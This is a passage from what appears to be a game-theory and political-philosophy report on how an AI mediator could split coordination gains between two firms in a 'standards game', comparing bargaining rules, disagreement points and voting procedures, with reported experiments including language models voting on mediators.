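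McAleer and colleagues compared this design with a mediator that punishes anyone who refuses to delegate. In simulations with learning agents, the two did about equally well in random games with two players and two actions, but the punishing mediator did worse in larger games. Unless everyone delegated at once, its punishments hurt the delegators too, and many agents stopped using it.

In another simulation, agents reserved restaurant tables, with tastes based partly on Yelp ratings. When the mediator's estimates of their tastes were wrong, the agents stopped delegating, and welfare fell back towards its level without a mediator. A central planner with the same wrong estimates would have done worse. This is evidence for letting parties opt out of a mediator that maximises welfare, though the simulated agents learn by trial and error, and people may respond differently.

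The floor is less helpful to B in the standards game. If both firms delegate, the payoffs depend on what they submit as follows.

| | B submits X | B submits Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits X** | 10, 2 | 10, 2 |
| **A submits Y** | 10, 2 | 3, 4 |

If the submitted actions don't match, both firms would get 0, so almost any outcome is an improvement and the mediator picks the one with the largest total. B keeps its 4 only if A also submits Y, but A does better by submitting X. Dividing A's payoffs by 5 would reverse the advantage, as it did for the plain sum.

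B can avoid this by refusing to delegate and adopting Y itself. If A expects that, its best reply is Y, and the payoffs are (3, 4). But if A submits X anyway, B gets 0 by refusing and 2 by delegating.

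## The view that the gains should be divided by a fairness or bargaining rule

Welfare maximisation leaves B with its worst efficient payoff. On another view, the designer should bind the mediator to a published rule for dividing the gains, so that B can see in advance the reason for its share.

Efficiency alone can't serve as that rule. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2024) describes a framework that brings learning agents to efficient equilibria, but in the standards game that would not rule out any value of p.

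In 2003, the computer scientists Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed an early set of rules for choosing a correlated equilibrium. In their method, correlated-Q learning, agents compute a correlated equilibrium at every step of a game, so they need a way to pick one. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of payoffs, the egalitarian rule the lowest payoff, and the republican rule the highest. Under the libertarian rule, each player finds the equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part in it.

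In the standards game, the utilitarian and republican versions both give p = 1. The libertarian version has A adopt X and B adopt Y, so both get nothing. Only the egalitarian version depends on how the firms share the gains. Bargaining theory offers three other rules that do.

### Bargaining over the mediator's distribution

Suppose A and B negotiate over p before they consult the mediator. Unlike most bargains, theirs needs no court or other enforcer. Every p gives a correlated equilibrium, so once the firms have agreed on p, each does best to follow the announcements.

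John Nash set out the standard model of such a negotiation in 1950. It consists of the set of payoff pairs that the parties could agree on and the disagreement point. Nash assumed that the set is convex, as the set of payoffs from correlated equilibria always is. The payoffs from Nash equilibria often don't form a convex set. In the standards game, for example, they are only three separate points.

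For now, let the disagreement point be the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives A 30/13 (2.31) and B 4/3 (1.33), the same payoffs that each can guarantee itself alone. The firms' gains over it are then

$$g_A = 3 + 7p - \tfrac{30}{13} \approx 0.69 + 7p, \qquad g_B = 4 - 2p - \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 2.67 - 2p.$$

### Maximin and equal gains

The maximin rule picks the equilibrium in which the worst-off party does best:

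$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_i\;\sum_a \mu(a)\,u_i(a) \quad\text{subject to the obedience constraints.}$$

A's payoff rises with p and B's falls, so the lower payoff is highest when the two are equal. Setting 3 + 7p equal to 4 − 2p gives p = 1/9, and each firm expects 3.78.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for this kind of rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people who had to choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it would make the worst place as good as possible. Under an axiom that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976, an option ranks at least as high as another if it is better for the worse-off of two parties and worse for the better-off one, provided that the better-off party stays ahead and nobody else is affected. Two milder requirements are that an option ranks higher if it helps somebody and hurts nobody, and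 that the parties' names don't matter. Only maximin, with ties broken by the next-worst-off party, satisfies all three.

The obvious objection is that under maximin no gain to one party, however large, can justify lowering the smallest payoff. Raising p by 0.1 from 1/9 would raise A's payoff by 0.7 and lower B's by 0.2. Maximin rules out the change, and would still rule it out if A gained 700. Anyone who thinks that a large enough benefit to one party can justify a small loss to another has to reject Hammond's axiom.

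The firms' payoffs at p = 1/9 are also equal only in expectation. Any particular pair of firms ends up with (10, 2) or (3, 4). A designer who applied maximin to these actual payoffs would always recommend Y, because its lowest payoff is 3 rather than 2. A promise to "help the worst-off party" therefore leaves open whether p is 0 or 1/9.

Maximin takes no account of what the parties had to begin with. The equal-gains rule instead raises both parties by the same amount from the disagreement point, as far as the available equilibria allow:

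$$\max_{\mu}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \mu(a)\,u_i(a) - d_i = t \;\text{ for every } i,$$

again with the obedience constraints, where $d_i$ is party $i$'s disagreement payoff. In the standards game, 0.69 + 7p = 2.67 − 2p gives p ≈ 0.22. Each firm gains 2.23, so A expects 4.54 and B expects 3.56.

Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. No available outcome may be better for everyone than the chosen one, parties in identical positions must get identical gains, and nobody may end up with less when the set of available outcomes grows. The last axiom is attractive for a mediator because it gives neither firm a reason to resist a new version that can coordinate them in more ways.

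Applying the equal-gains rule literally can be wasteful. Suppose B could gain only by matching on X, which gives A a gain of 7.69 and B a gain of 0.67. Equalizing the gains would require A to give up about 7 without any benefit to B. A sensible designer would let A keep the money, which turns the rule into maximin applied to gains.

### Nash's product

The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains:

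$$\max_{\mu}\;\prod_i \Bigl(\sum_a \mu(a)\,u_i(a) - d_i\Bigr).$$

In the standards game, the product of the two firms' gains is 1.85 at p = 0 and 5.13 at p = 1. It peaks at 7.18 when p ≈ 0.62, where A expects 7.32 and B expects 2.77. Near the peak, raising p by 0.01 increases A's gain by 1.4 per cent and reduces B's by 1.4 per cent. Away from the peak, changing p can raise one firm's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's, so the product can still rise.

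Nash didn't start from the product. He listed four properties that a reasonable settlement should have and proved that only this formula has them all:

- Efficiency: no available outcome is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: restating one party's payoffs in other units, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which outcome the rule selects.
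- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen leaves the choice unchanged.

The standards game illustrates the proof. Its efficient outcomes lie on the line $g_A + 3.5\,g_B = 10.03$. Scale invariance allows A's gain to be measured in units of 5.01 and B's in units of 1.43, which turns the line into x + y = 2. The line stops at p = 0 and p = 1, but if it were extended to both axes, it would be symmetric, and symmetry and efficiency would then require the outcome (1, 1). Neither extension contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the choice stays the same when they are removed. In the original units, A gains 5.01 and B gains 1.43, as in the Nash solution. If the efficient outcomes form a curve instead of a line, the same argument applies to the line that touches the curve at the point with the largest product of gains.

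### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

The missing ends of the line seem relevant to what each firm can reasonably claim. If the line ran to the axes, A could get up to 12.33 and B up to 4.20. In fact, A can get at most 10 and B at most 4, which reduces A's largest possible gain by 23 per cent and B's by 7 per cent. Nash's solution is the same whether or not the ends are missing.

Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each party should get the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. If $m_i$ is the best payoff that party $i$ can get in any available outcome that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point, the rule picks the efficient outcome where

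$$\frac{u_A - d_A}{m_A - d_A} = \frac{u_B - d_B}{m_B - d_B}.$$

In the standards game, A's largest gain is 7.69 and B's is 2.67. When p ≈ 0.55, each gets 59 per cent of its largest gain, for payoffs of 6.84 to A and 2.90 to B.

Kalai and Smorodinsky keep Nash's first three axioms and replace the fourth with a form of monotonicity. Suppose two partners can choose between deals worth (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0), or any lottery over these, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's rule selects (75, 75), which maximizes the product of their payoffs. If a deal worth (100, 70) is added, the second partner could have more than before at every positive payoff for the first. But Nash's rule then selects the new deal, since 100 × 70 is larger than 75 × 75, and the second partner's payoff falls from 75 to 70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would instead give both partners about 77.

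But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's choice can change when outcomes that nobody would have chosen are ruled out. If a regulator bans any p above 0.7, Nash's solution stays at 0.62, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice drops from 0.55 to 0.44 because the most A could get is now 7.9 instead of 10. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the possibility of getting 10 was ever a legitimate part of A's claim.

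The rule can also fail when a mediator has more than two clients. Suppose a mediator can award a contract either to parties 1 and 3 or to parties 2 and 3, and the contract is worth 1 to each party that gets it. Party 3 gains 1 in every lottery over the two awards, while the expected gains of parties 1 and 2 add up to 1, so no lottery gives all three the same fraction of their best payoff.

The four rules give the following results in the standards game.

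| Rule | p | A expects | B expects | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.11 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 1.47 | 2.44 |
| Equal gains | 0.22 | 4.54 | 3.56 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.55 | 6.84 | 2.90 | 4.53 | 1.57 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.62 | 7.32 | 2.77 | 5.01 | 1.43 |

Each of these rules can reasonably be defended, but A's expected payoff is almost twice as high under one as under another. A designer who promises to divide the gains "fairly" has therefore promised very little until they specify the rule.

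### What each rule depends on

The rules also need different information. The next table shows the p each rule selects when one input changes. The last column uses a disagreement point from earlier in the report, in which, without a mediator, the firms would both adopt Y 80 per cent of the time and mismatch the other 20 per cent.

| Rule | As above | A's payoffs divided by 5 | Disagreement point (0, 0) | Disagreement point (2.4, 3.2) |
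|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Equal gains | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

Dividing A's payoffs by 5 doesn't change what A wants, but it makes A look worse off, so maximin moves all the way to A's favourite outcome. The same change moved the welfare rule all the way to B's favourite. The equal-gains rule also shifts a long way. Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule don't move, because they compare each firm's gains only with that firm's other gains, so they suit cases where the parties have no common unit for their payoffs.

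Maximin is simple to apply because it doesn't require knowing what would happen without the mediator, but this can also make it unacceptable to one of the parties. If the firms would otherwise both adopt X half the time and both adopt Y the other half, A would expect 6.5 without the mediator. Maximin would offer A 3.78, so A would refuse to take part. The other three rules never give anyone less than the disagreement payoff, but someone has to determine what that payoff is.

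### Who sets the disagreement point

For the standards game, the Nash solution comes down to a short formula, valid whenever the result lies between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{22 + 2d_A - 7d_B}{28}.$$

Adding 1 to either firm's disagreement payoff raises that firm's final payoff by 0.5. A designer that can't set p directly can still change the result a lot by choosing what counts as disagreement. Across the three disagreement points in the table, p ranges from 0.16 to 0.79, and B's payoff falls from 3.69 to 2.43 as p rises.

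Using the equilibrium that the firms would play without a mediator as the disagreement point requires choosing among the game's three Nash equilibria, which is the problem the rule was supposed to solve. If the designer chooses "both adopt X" or "both adopt Y", the Nash solution selects that same equilibrium, with p = 1 for X and p = 0 for Y.

Nash's own answer, in 1953, was to let the parties set the disagreement point. Each announces a threat, the action it will take if the talks fail, and the payoffs from the two threats become that point. Under the formula, A wants to maximize $2d_A - 7d_B$ and B wants to minimize it. The quantity is 6 if both threaten X, −22 if both threaten Y, and 0 if the threats don't match. A therefore does better by threatening X and B by threatening Y, regardless of the other's threat. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and p rises to 0.79, with payoffs of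 8.5 for A and 2.43 for B.

This method needs no outside judgement, but it needs binding threats. If the talks failed and A went ahead with X, B would rather adopt X and get 2 than carry out its threat and get nothing. A delegation mediator could carry out the threats for both firms, but B would be better off if the mediator didn't, since B gets 2.77 when the disagreement point is the mixed equilibrium.

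Sákovics, an economist, and a co-author propose a theory of bargaining in which the agreement depends on how the conflict would end if the parties failed to agree. The theory replaces the fixed disagreement point with a function that assigns a disagreement point to every set of possible outcomes. One can think of the parties as reaching a series of partial agreements, each reflecting their relative power at that stage. The theory describes what strong and weak parties would settle for, so a designer who adopted it would pass the existing balance of power on to B. In the standards game, a large A that could survive years of incompatible products would get more than a small A.

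The designer could also build that power in openly by dropping Nash's symmetry axiom, which requires equal weights. The other three axioms allow a weighted product of the gains, in which A's gain has an exponent of α and B's an exponent of 1 − α, and the designer can choose α. In the standards game, A then gains 10.03α, as long as p stays between 0 and 1. Equal weights give A the 5.01 above, and α = 0.3 gives A a gain of 3.01 and p ≈ 0.33.

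*Bargained-correlated equilibria* (Tedeschi 1995) uses bargaining to select a correlated equilibrium. In an online discussion about how to choose a correlated equilibrium in asymmetric games, one reader of the article considered its definition of the disagreement point the key step and found the reasoning behind it plausible. The reader noticed that the players could never reach this point, but wasn't sure whether that mattered or whether the point had to be fair to them.

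Nash's formula doesn't require a disagreement point that the firms can reach. In the standards game, A gets 0 only if the firms mismatch, and then B gets 0 too, so no combination of actions gives (0, 2). The formula still works with (0, 2) and returns p ≈ 0.29. But B can't say that it gives up 2 by agreeing, because it could never have had 2 while A got 0. Since (0, 2) isn't a real alternative to agreement, the designer has to defend it as a claim about what each party deserves.

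A designer can limit its own discretion by fixing a formula for the disagreement point before it knows who the parties are. The payoff each party can guarantee itself is a good candidate, because it depends only on the game's payoffs and not on how many equilibria the game has. Nash's threats also depend only on the payoffs, but in the standards game they lower B's payoff by another 0.34. The designer still has to choose between the two formulas, but that leaves it much less discretion than setting p case by case.

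### Bargaining rules inside learning systems

Researchers have already used Nash's product to select correlated equilibria in software. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) describes a method meant to train agents that negotiate well with strangers. The method keeps a pool of strategies for each player. It repeatedly computes a distribution over the pool, trains new strategies that do well against that distribution, and adds them to the pool. One option for the distribution is the correlated equilibrium with the largest Nash product.

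They maximise the logarithm of the product,

$$\sum_i \log\bigl(u_i(\mu) - d_i\bigr),$$

which has the same maximum and is concave in μ, so standard solvers can find it. Several distributions may reach that maximum, and Li and colleagues suggest adding a small preference for spread-out distributions to break the tie. The tie-break can't change the split. The logarithm is strictly concave in the payoffs themselves, so every distribution that reaches the maximum gives each party the same expected payoff. Welfare maximisation lacks this property, which is why a detail of the software could give one driver the right of way every time.

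They point to Chicken and to a symmetric Battle of the Sexes, where the rule alternates evenly between the two asymmetric outcomes. This is reassuring but is little help in choosing between rules, because any rule that treats interchangeable players alike and wastes nothing would do the same in these games.

In Li and colleagues' first experiment, agents played Colored Trails, a game in which two players each offer to trade chips with a third, who accepts one offer or neither. Five of the six methods that came closest to the efficient outcomes were based on Nash bargaining. The best of these, by a clear margin, maximised the Nash product over all joint distributions and ignored the obedience constraints. The result is evidence that maximising the product steers training towards efficient deals, but a mediator whose principals are free to disobey couldn't use that version.

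Li and colleagues also had 129 people play 547 games of Deal or No Deal against five trained agents. Two players divide five to seven items, which they value differently, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten turns. Against the agent that Li and colleagues had picked as the fairest, people earned 7.39 on average and the agent earned 5.98. The average over both sides was 6.69, compared with 6.93 when people played each other, and the confidence intervals overlap. An agent trained only by playing against itself earned more, 6.50, while its human partners earned 5.86.

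The fair agent used the Nash product to evaluate positions while it searched for its next move. However, Li and colleagues selected it from more than a hundred trained agents because it produced little inequality, and its training used a different rule, maximum-Gini selection, to choose equilibria. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can be built to negotiate generously with people, but not how people would respond to a mediator that picks equilibria by Nash's rule. The game's rules also fix the disagreement point at zero for both players, so the experiment doesn't address the hardest question, which is how to set that point.

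### Asking people to design a fair mediator

A rule is useful only if a designer can carry it out. Anufriev and colleagues tested this for maximin in an experiment where students wrote recommendation schemes for robot players. Each student had a bucket of 24 balls and coloured the two halves of every ball red or blue. For each pair of robots, the computer drew a ball at random and gave each robot one half, whose colour was its recommended action. The students could build 2,925 different distributions.

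The robots knew what was in the bucket. If they followed every recommendation, the student earned the lower of the robots' average payoffs. Each point was worth six dollars, and one randomly chosen game counted for payment. After each of five attempts, students learned whether the robots had followed the recommendations and whether a better scheme existed.

Besides the two games reported earlier, the students worked on Matching Pennies, in which the players' interests are directly opposed, and on two versions of Chicken. The shares who found the best scheme were:

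| Game | Found the best scheme |
|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 79% |
| Matching Pennies | 73% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 37% |
| Chicken, version 2 | 30% |
| Chicken, version 1 | 18% |

The figures for Chicken are low partly because many students found a scheme that worked but not the best one. In version 1, 37 per cent of first attempts were schemes that the robots would follow, and the most common first attempt told both robots to cooperate every time. By the fifth round, 93 per cent of students had a scheme that worked. Many of them alternated between the two asymmetric outcomes, as a traffic light does, which gives each robot 3.5. The best scheme also recommends mutual cooperation a third of the time and gives each robot 4. So most students learned to satisfy the obedience constraint and treat the robots equally, but often missed this additional gain.

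The experiment doesn't show whether the students thought maximin was the right rule, because the pay scheme set that goal for them. It measures only their skill at reaching it. It also can't separate maximin from its rivals, because all five games are symmetric. In the Battle of the Sexes that the students saw, with payoffs of (6, 2) and (2, 6), all four rules in this section give the even split as long as the disagreement point is symmetric too. Anufriev and colleagues leave games with unequal payoffs to later research, and these are the only games in which a designer has to choose between the rules.

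### Did fairness evolve to select equilibria?

The economist Ken Binmore argues, most accessibly in *Natural Justice* (2005), that human fairness norms exist to select among equilibria. On his account, the repeated interactions of social life have many equilibria, and groups that settled quickly on an efficient one did better than groups that quarrelled over the choice. Fairness norms spread because they let people coordinate on one equilibrium without a fight. If he is right, a designer who adopts a fairness rule uses the mechanism that people already rely on when they have no mediator.

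Binmore also thinks the norms follow a particular rule, a weighted form of equal gains. Like Rawls, he imagines people agreeing on an arrangement before they know which role they will have, but he assumes that nobody outside the group can hold them to the agreement. In the standards game, two firms whose roles depend on a coin toss would, as before, both choose p = 1. The firm that ends up in B's position gets 2 and would like to toss again. If no one can stop it from demanding another toss, the agreement lasts only if neither role is worse than the other, which brings back an egalitarian division. Binmore measures the parties' gains from the status quo and weighs them by standards of comparison that each culture has evolved. With an outside enforcer, he would expect the parties to maximise the weighted sum instead.

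His argument explains why a firm in B's position might reasonably reject the welfare rule even though it would have accepted the rule before the toss.

The weak point of the theory is that some choice of weights makes it consistent with any division a society practises. In the standards game, equal weighted gains lead to p = 0 if a unit of A's gain counts for 3.85 units of B's, and to p = 1 if it counts for 0.09. Binmore can reply that a culture's weights change slowly, so an observer could estimate them from one kind of dealing and use them to predict another. That would test the theory, but only within a single culture. An AI system that advises firms in forty countries would have no single set of weights to estimate.

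A norm can also survive for reasons unrelated to fairness. A custom that always gives the better role to one sex or caste selects an equilibrium quickly and without conflict, and nobody gains by defying it alone. Binmore would largely accept this, because he describes how moral norms arise and denies that there is any higher standard to judge them by. But a designer has to justify to B why p is 0.55 and not 0.11, and the fact that people somewhere have settled on such a division doesn't justify it unless B is among them.

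## The view that the parties should choose the rule themselves

B would have less to complain about if it had helped choose the rule. On this view, finding a good division doesn't give a designer the right to impose it, so A and B should choose p themselves.

### A good outcome and the right to choose it

The political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, makes this argument about what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the search engines, social networks and AI systems through which people now deal with one another. He counts any ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs or desires as power. Governing, in his terms, means settling a community's norms, putting them into practice and, if necessary, enforcing them. He asks what those who govern use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right.

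Suppose the designer sets p = 0.5 because it thinks this is best for both firms. That answers only the "what" question. If nothing binds the designer to its choice, it could still change its mind, and Lazar treats freedom from that kind of risk as part of liberty. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce the risk and give the firms some power over the designer.

Even then, the designer alone would decide what counts as best, which is what A and B disagree about. Lazar thinks this treats the firms as less than the designer's equals, because they are just as entitled to make such judgements. It also leaves them without control over the terms they live under. He concludes that the right to govern must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

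Lazar's example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it lacks authority because it exists only by the company's decision. By the same reasoning, a company could publish Nash's formula, apply it exactly and hear every appeal, and still have no right to set p.

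Authorisation also matters because a designer will sometimes misjudge what X and Y are worth to the firms. Firms that had authorised the procedure would have a weaker complaint about an honest error than firms that had no say in it.

Lazar argues that, except in emergencies, nobody should override these objections if they could resolve them with reasonable effort. Asking two firms how to set p takes little effort. Polling every pair of drivers who meet at a crossing would take a lot, but the drivers could authorise the city once to run all its traffic lights.

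Lazar worries mostly about software that removes options, such as a virtual world that stops one user's avatar from touching another's. A mediator that only recommends is closer to law. Lazar points out that law has to be public to work, since people can't follow rules they don't know, and that anyone can disobey it openly and invite others to join. A mediator's distribution also has to be public, and B can ignore its recommendations, but will do worse unless A ignores them too.

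Sometimes not even the designer has chosen the rule. Anthropic trained its Claude models on a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. Lazar describes the first version as an unranked collection with many overlaps and conflicts, which left most of the weighing to the model. A mediator instructed only to be fair would also have to do the weighing itself. It might settle on p = 0.11 or p = 0.62 without the firms or the company having chosen either value.

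### Whether an acceptable rule needs a vote

Defenders of a published rule can reply that a rule everyone would accept doesn't need a vote. A city doesn't poll drivers before giving each road half of the green time. Lazar discusses two accounts of state authority that support this reply. Rawls holds that a state may coerce its citizens under a constitution whose essentials they couldn't reasonably reject, even if they never voted for it. Joseph Raz holds that people have reason to obey an authority if obeying it reliably leads them to decisions that fit their own reasons better than judging for themselves would.

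Raz's test doesn't determine p, because both firms do better at every p than in the mixed equilibrium. Rawls's test excludes more. B could reasonably reject a mediator that kept both firms in the mixed equilibrium to sell them converters. But A could reasonably reject maximin, because it gives no weight to how much A gives up, and B could reasonably reject the Nash solution, because A gets most of the gain.

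The reply therefore works at the crossing, where every plausible rule gives the same answer, but not in the standards game, where sensible rules disagree and reasoning about what the firms would accept cannot determine a single p.

Actual consent isn't sufficient either. If most voters were firms in A's position, they could vote for p = 1 and leave every B firm with a payoff of 2. Lazar can accept that consent isn't sufficient, since he requires good ends and fair procedures as well as authority.

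The remaining disagreement is about whether authority matters in its own right. Two mediators might both set p = 0.55, one because the firms chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the other because the company chose it. Their payoffs would be identical today, but someone who cares only about outcomes could still prefer the first, because the firms could revise its rule and the company might change the rule in the second. Lazar would prefer the first even if the company were certain never to change the rule.

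### Language models that vote on a mediator

*CoopEval* includes an experiment in which the players themselves propose a delegation mediator and vote on it. The players were six language models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

They played four social dilemmas, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, these were:

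- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5 and gain by undercutting the other
- a Public Goods game, in which three players decide whether to pay into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally
- a Trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

Every game with a mediator had three stages. First, each player proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would play for its delegators, depending on how many players delegated. The players then voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and a random draw broke ties. Finally, each player either delegated to the winning mediator or acted alone.

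Without any mechanism, the models got on average only about 7 per cent of the way from everyone defecting to everyone cooperating. The vote and the mediator raised this to about 70 per cent, but the results differed widely between games.

| Game | Payoff if all defect | Payoff if all cooperate | Average with a mediator | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.83 | 83% |
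| Trust | 4 | 10 | 8.83 | 81% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 2 | 5 | 4.00 | 67% |
| Public Goods | 1 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 47% |

In 70 to 90 per cent of cases, the models made at least one proposal that every player approved. This range covers both mediators and payment contracts, which the models proposed and voted on in the same way. The exceptions were mediators in the Public Goods game and contracts in the Trust game.

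The quality of the proposed mediators was a bigger problem than agreeing on one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games, mostly because of the weaker models' proposals. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to a mediator after it had won.

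The researchers then simulated a population that gradually switched to higher-scoring models. Under mediation, the share of the gain rose to 100 per cent.

We can learn little from these results about who gets what. The mediator must play the same action for everyone who delegates, and in all four games players who take the same action get the same payoff. Full delegation therefore always splits the total equally, even in the Trust game, the only one of the four that isn't symmetric. No model could propose a mediator like the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma scheme described earlier, which lets one delegator exploit another. *CoopEval* also tested Stag Hunt, a coordination game, but both players prefer the same equilibrium in that game.

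The payment contracts did allow unequal results. A contract attached a payment to each action and took effect only if every player signed. In the Public Goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 with contracts, less than the 1 it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have had under full cooperation. Claude's figure varied a great deal (±0.62), and *CoopEval* attributes such results to Claude being "overly nice" while some other models still defected. Still, a player can sign an agreement and end up worse off. A contract of this kind also couldn't compensate B in the standards game. The payment for an action is the same whichever player takes it, so the payments cancel out when both firms adopt X.

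The models voted under a procedure that the researchers wrote. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents this kind of research as guidance for designers of multi-agent systems, who need to know which arrangements support cooperation. Designers who let the parties vote on the rule still choose the voting procedure.

### Choosing p by vote, veto, offers or lottery

The procedure matters a great deal in the standards game. The table assumes that both firms will follow whatever they choose and, for every procedure except alternating offers, that they would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium.

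| Procedure | Resulting p | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, two firms | None, because every vote ties | The tie-break |
| Majority vote, many firms | 0 or 1 | Which side has more votes |
| One proposal that both must accept | Whatever the proposer likes | Who proposes |
| Striking rules from a list in turn | 0.55 | Who writes the list |
| Alternating offers | 0.85 if A starts, 0.72 if B starts | Who starts, and who can wait longer |
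| Coin toss between the firms' choices | 0.5 on average | The odds of the coin |

If 51 firms are in A's position and 49 are in B's, p = 1 wins a majority vote against every alternative, and if the numbers are reversed, p = 0 does. The result therefore depends on who gets a vote, for example on whether a company with ten subsidiaries has ten votes. The size of each side's gains and losses doesn't affect it.

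**Unanimity and veto.** Both firms do better under every p than in the mixed equilibrium, so each would accept any single proposal, even the other's favourite. A designer who makes the only proposal can therefore choose any p and truthfully report that both firms agreed. Once a mediator is running, any change in p hurts one of the firms, which blocks it, so requiring unanimity keeps the designer's original setting in place. Giving each firm a veto has the same effect.

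**Striking from a list.** Vetoes work better when each firm has a limited number of them. Employers and unions often choose an arbitrator by taking turns striking names from a list. Suppose the list is maximin (p = 0.11), equal gains (0.22), Kalai–Smorodinsky (0.55), Nash bargaining (0.62) and welfare maximisation (1). A strikes the two lowest and B the two highest, so 0.55 remains whoever goes first. But if the list's author replaces welfare maximisation with "always Y", which gives p = 0, equal gains remains instead, and B's expected payoff rises from 2.90 to 3.56.

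**Alternating offers.** The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this procedure in 1982. One firm offers a value of p, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer one round later, and so on. Suppose that the firms earn nothing until they agree, and that a payoff one round later is worth 90 per cent as much to them. Each firm then offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and waiting:

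$$4 - 2p_A = 0.9\,(4 - 2p_B), \qquad 3 + 7p_B = 0.9\,(3 + 7p_A),$$

where $p_A$ is A's offer and $p_B$ is B's. The solution is $p_A \approx 0.85$ and $p_B \approx 0.72$, and the other firm accepts the opening offer at once.

As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and both offers approach 0.79, the Nash bargaining solution when disagreement gives both firms 0. If the mediator instead kept the firms in the mixed equilibrium while they talked, the offers would approach 0.62. So whoever programs the mediator's behavior during the talks also influences the deal.

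Patience matters even more. Suppose a payoff one round later is worth 95 per cent as much to A but only 90 per cent as much to B. A can then open with p = 1. The best counter-offer for B that A would accept is p = 0.93, which is worth only 1.93 to B after the delay, so B accepts p = 1 and gets 2.

In a coin toss, each firm names its favourite p and a fair coin picks one. A names 1 and B names 0, so A expects 6.5 and B expects 3. Unlike the bargaining rules, this doesn't require anyone to measure payoffs or settle on a disagreement point. However, a coin toss ignores compromises. The two partners in the last section, who could have had 75 each, would expect only 50 each from tossing a coin between their favourite deals. In the standards game, no compromise gives both firms more than the coin does, because the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line. But A could still object to even odds,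 for instance because it has ten times as many customers.

The approval vote in *CoopEval* could lead to the same result. If each firm proposes its favourite mediator and approves only that one, the vote ties and a random draw picks the mediator, as a coin flip would.

However, the vote has other equilibria. *CoopEval* proves that proposing, voting and delegating can lead, in equilibrium, to any joint action that is better for every player than some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, everyone proposes the same mediator and approves no other. If a different mediator wins, they ignore it and play that Nash equilibrium. Matching on X and matching on Y are both better for both firms than the mixed equilibrium, so the vote can settle on either. The outcome depends on which mediator each firm expects the other to respect, and the vote doesn't determine that.

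Each procedure favours someone, so A and B could argue about the procedure just as they argued about p. As with p, they are more likely to agree if they don't yet know which of them will be in A's position, or if one procedure has to cover many different games.

### Doing without a trusted mediator

After the firms agree on p, they still have to trust the mediator to draw X with that probability. A mediator that promised p = 0.5 could announce X 60 per cent of the time, and the firms would need many rounds to notice.

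In the standards game, the firms can make the draw themselves. For p = 0.25, each firm secretly picks a whole number from 1 to 4 at random. They reveal the numbers at the same moment and adopt X if the sum is divisible by 4. If either firm picks at random, the chance of X is one in four whatever the other picks. Once the result is known, neither firm gains by departing from it alone. The reveal must be simultaneous because a firm that saw the other's number first could choose the outcome.

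The crossing is harder, because the better schemes rely on private recommendations. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, solve this with a machine that makes no random choices and tells everyone the same thing. In their example, a version of Chicken, each driver gets 7 if both wait and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 8 and the other gets 3. The target distribution has both waiting half the time and each driver going alone a quarter of the time. It gives each driver 6.25 on average, while no lottery over the game's Nash equilibria gives both more than 6.

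Each driver privately sends the machine a random number from 1 to 4. The machine looks up the pair in a public table and announces the letter it finds there.

| | Driver 2 sends 1 | Driver 2 sends 2 | Driver 2 sends 3 | Driver 2 sends 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 sends 1 | a | a | a | b |
| Driver 1 sends 2 | a | a | b | a |
| Driver 1 sends 3 | a | b | b | b |
| Driver 1 sends 4 | b | a | b | b |

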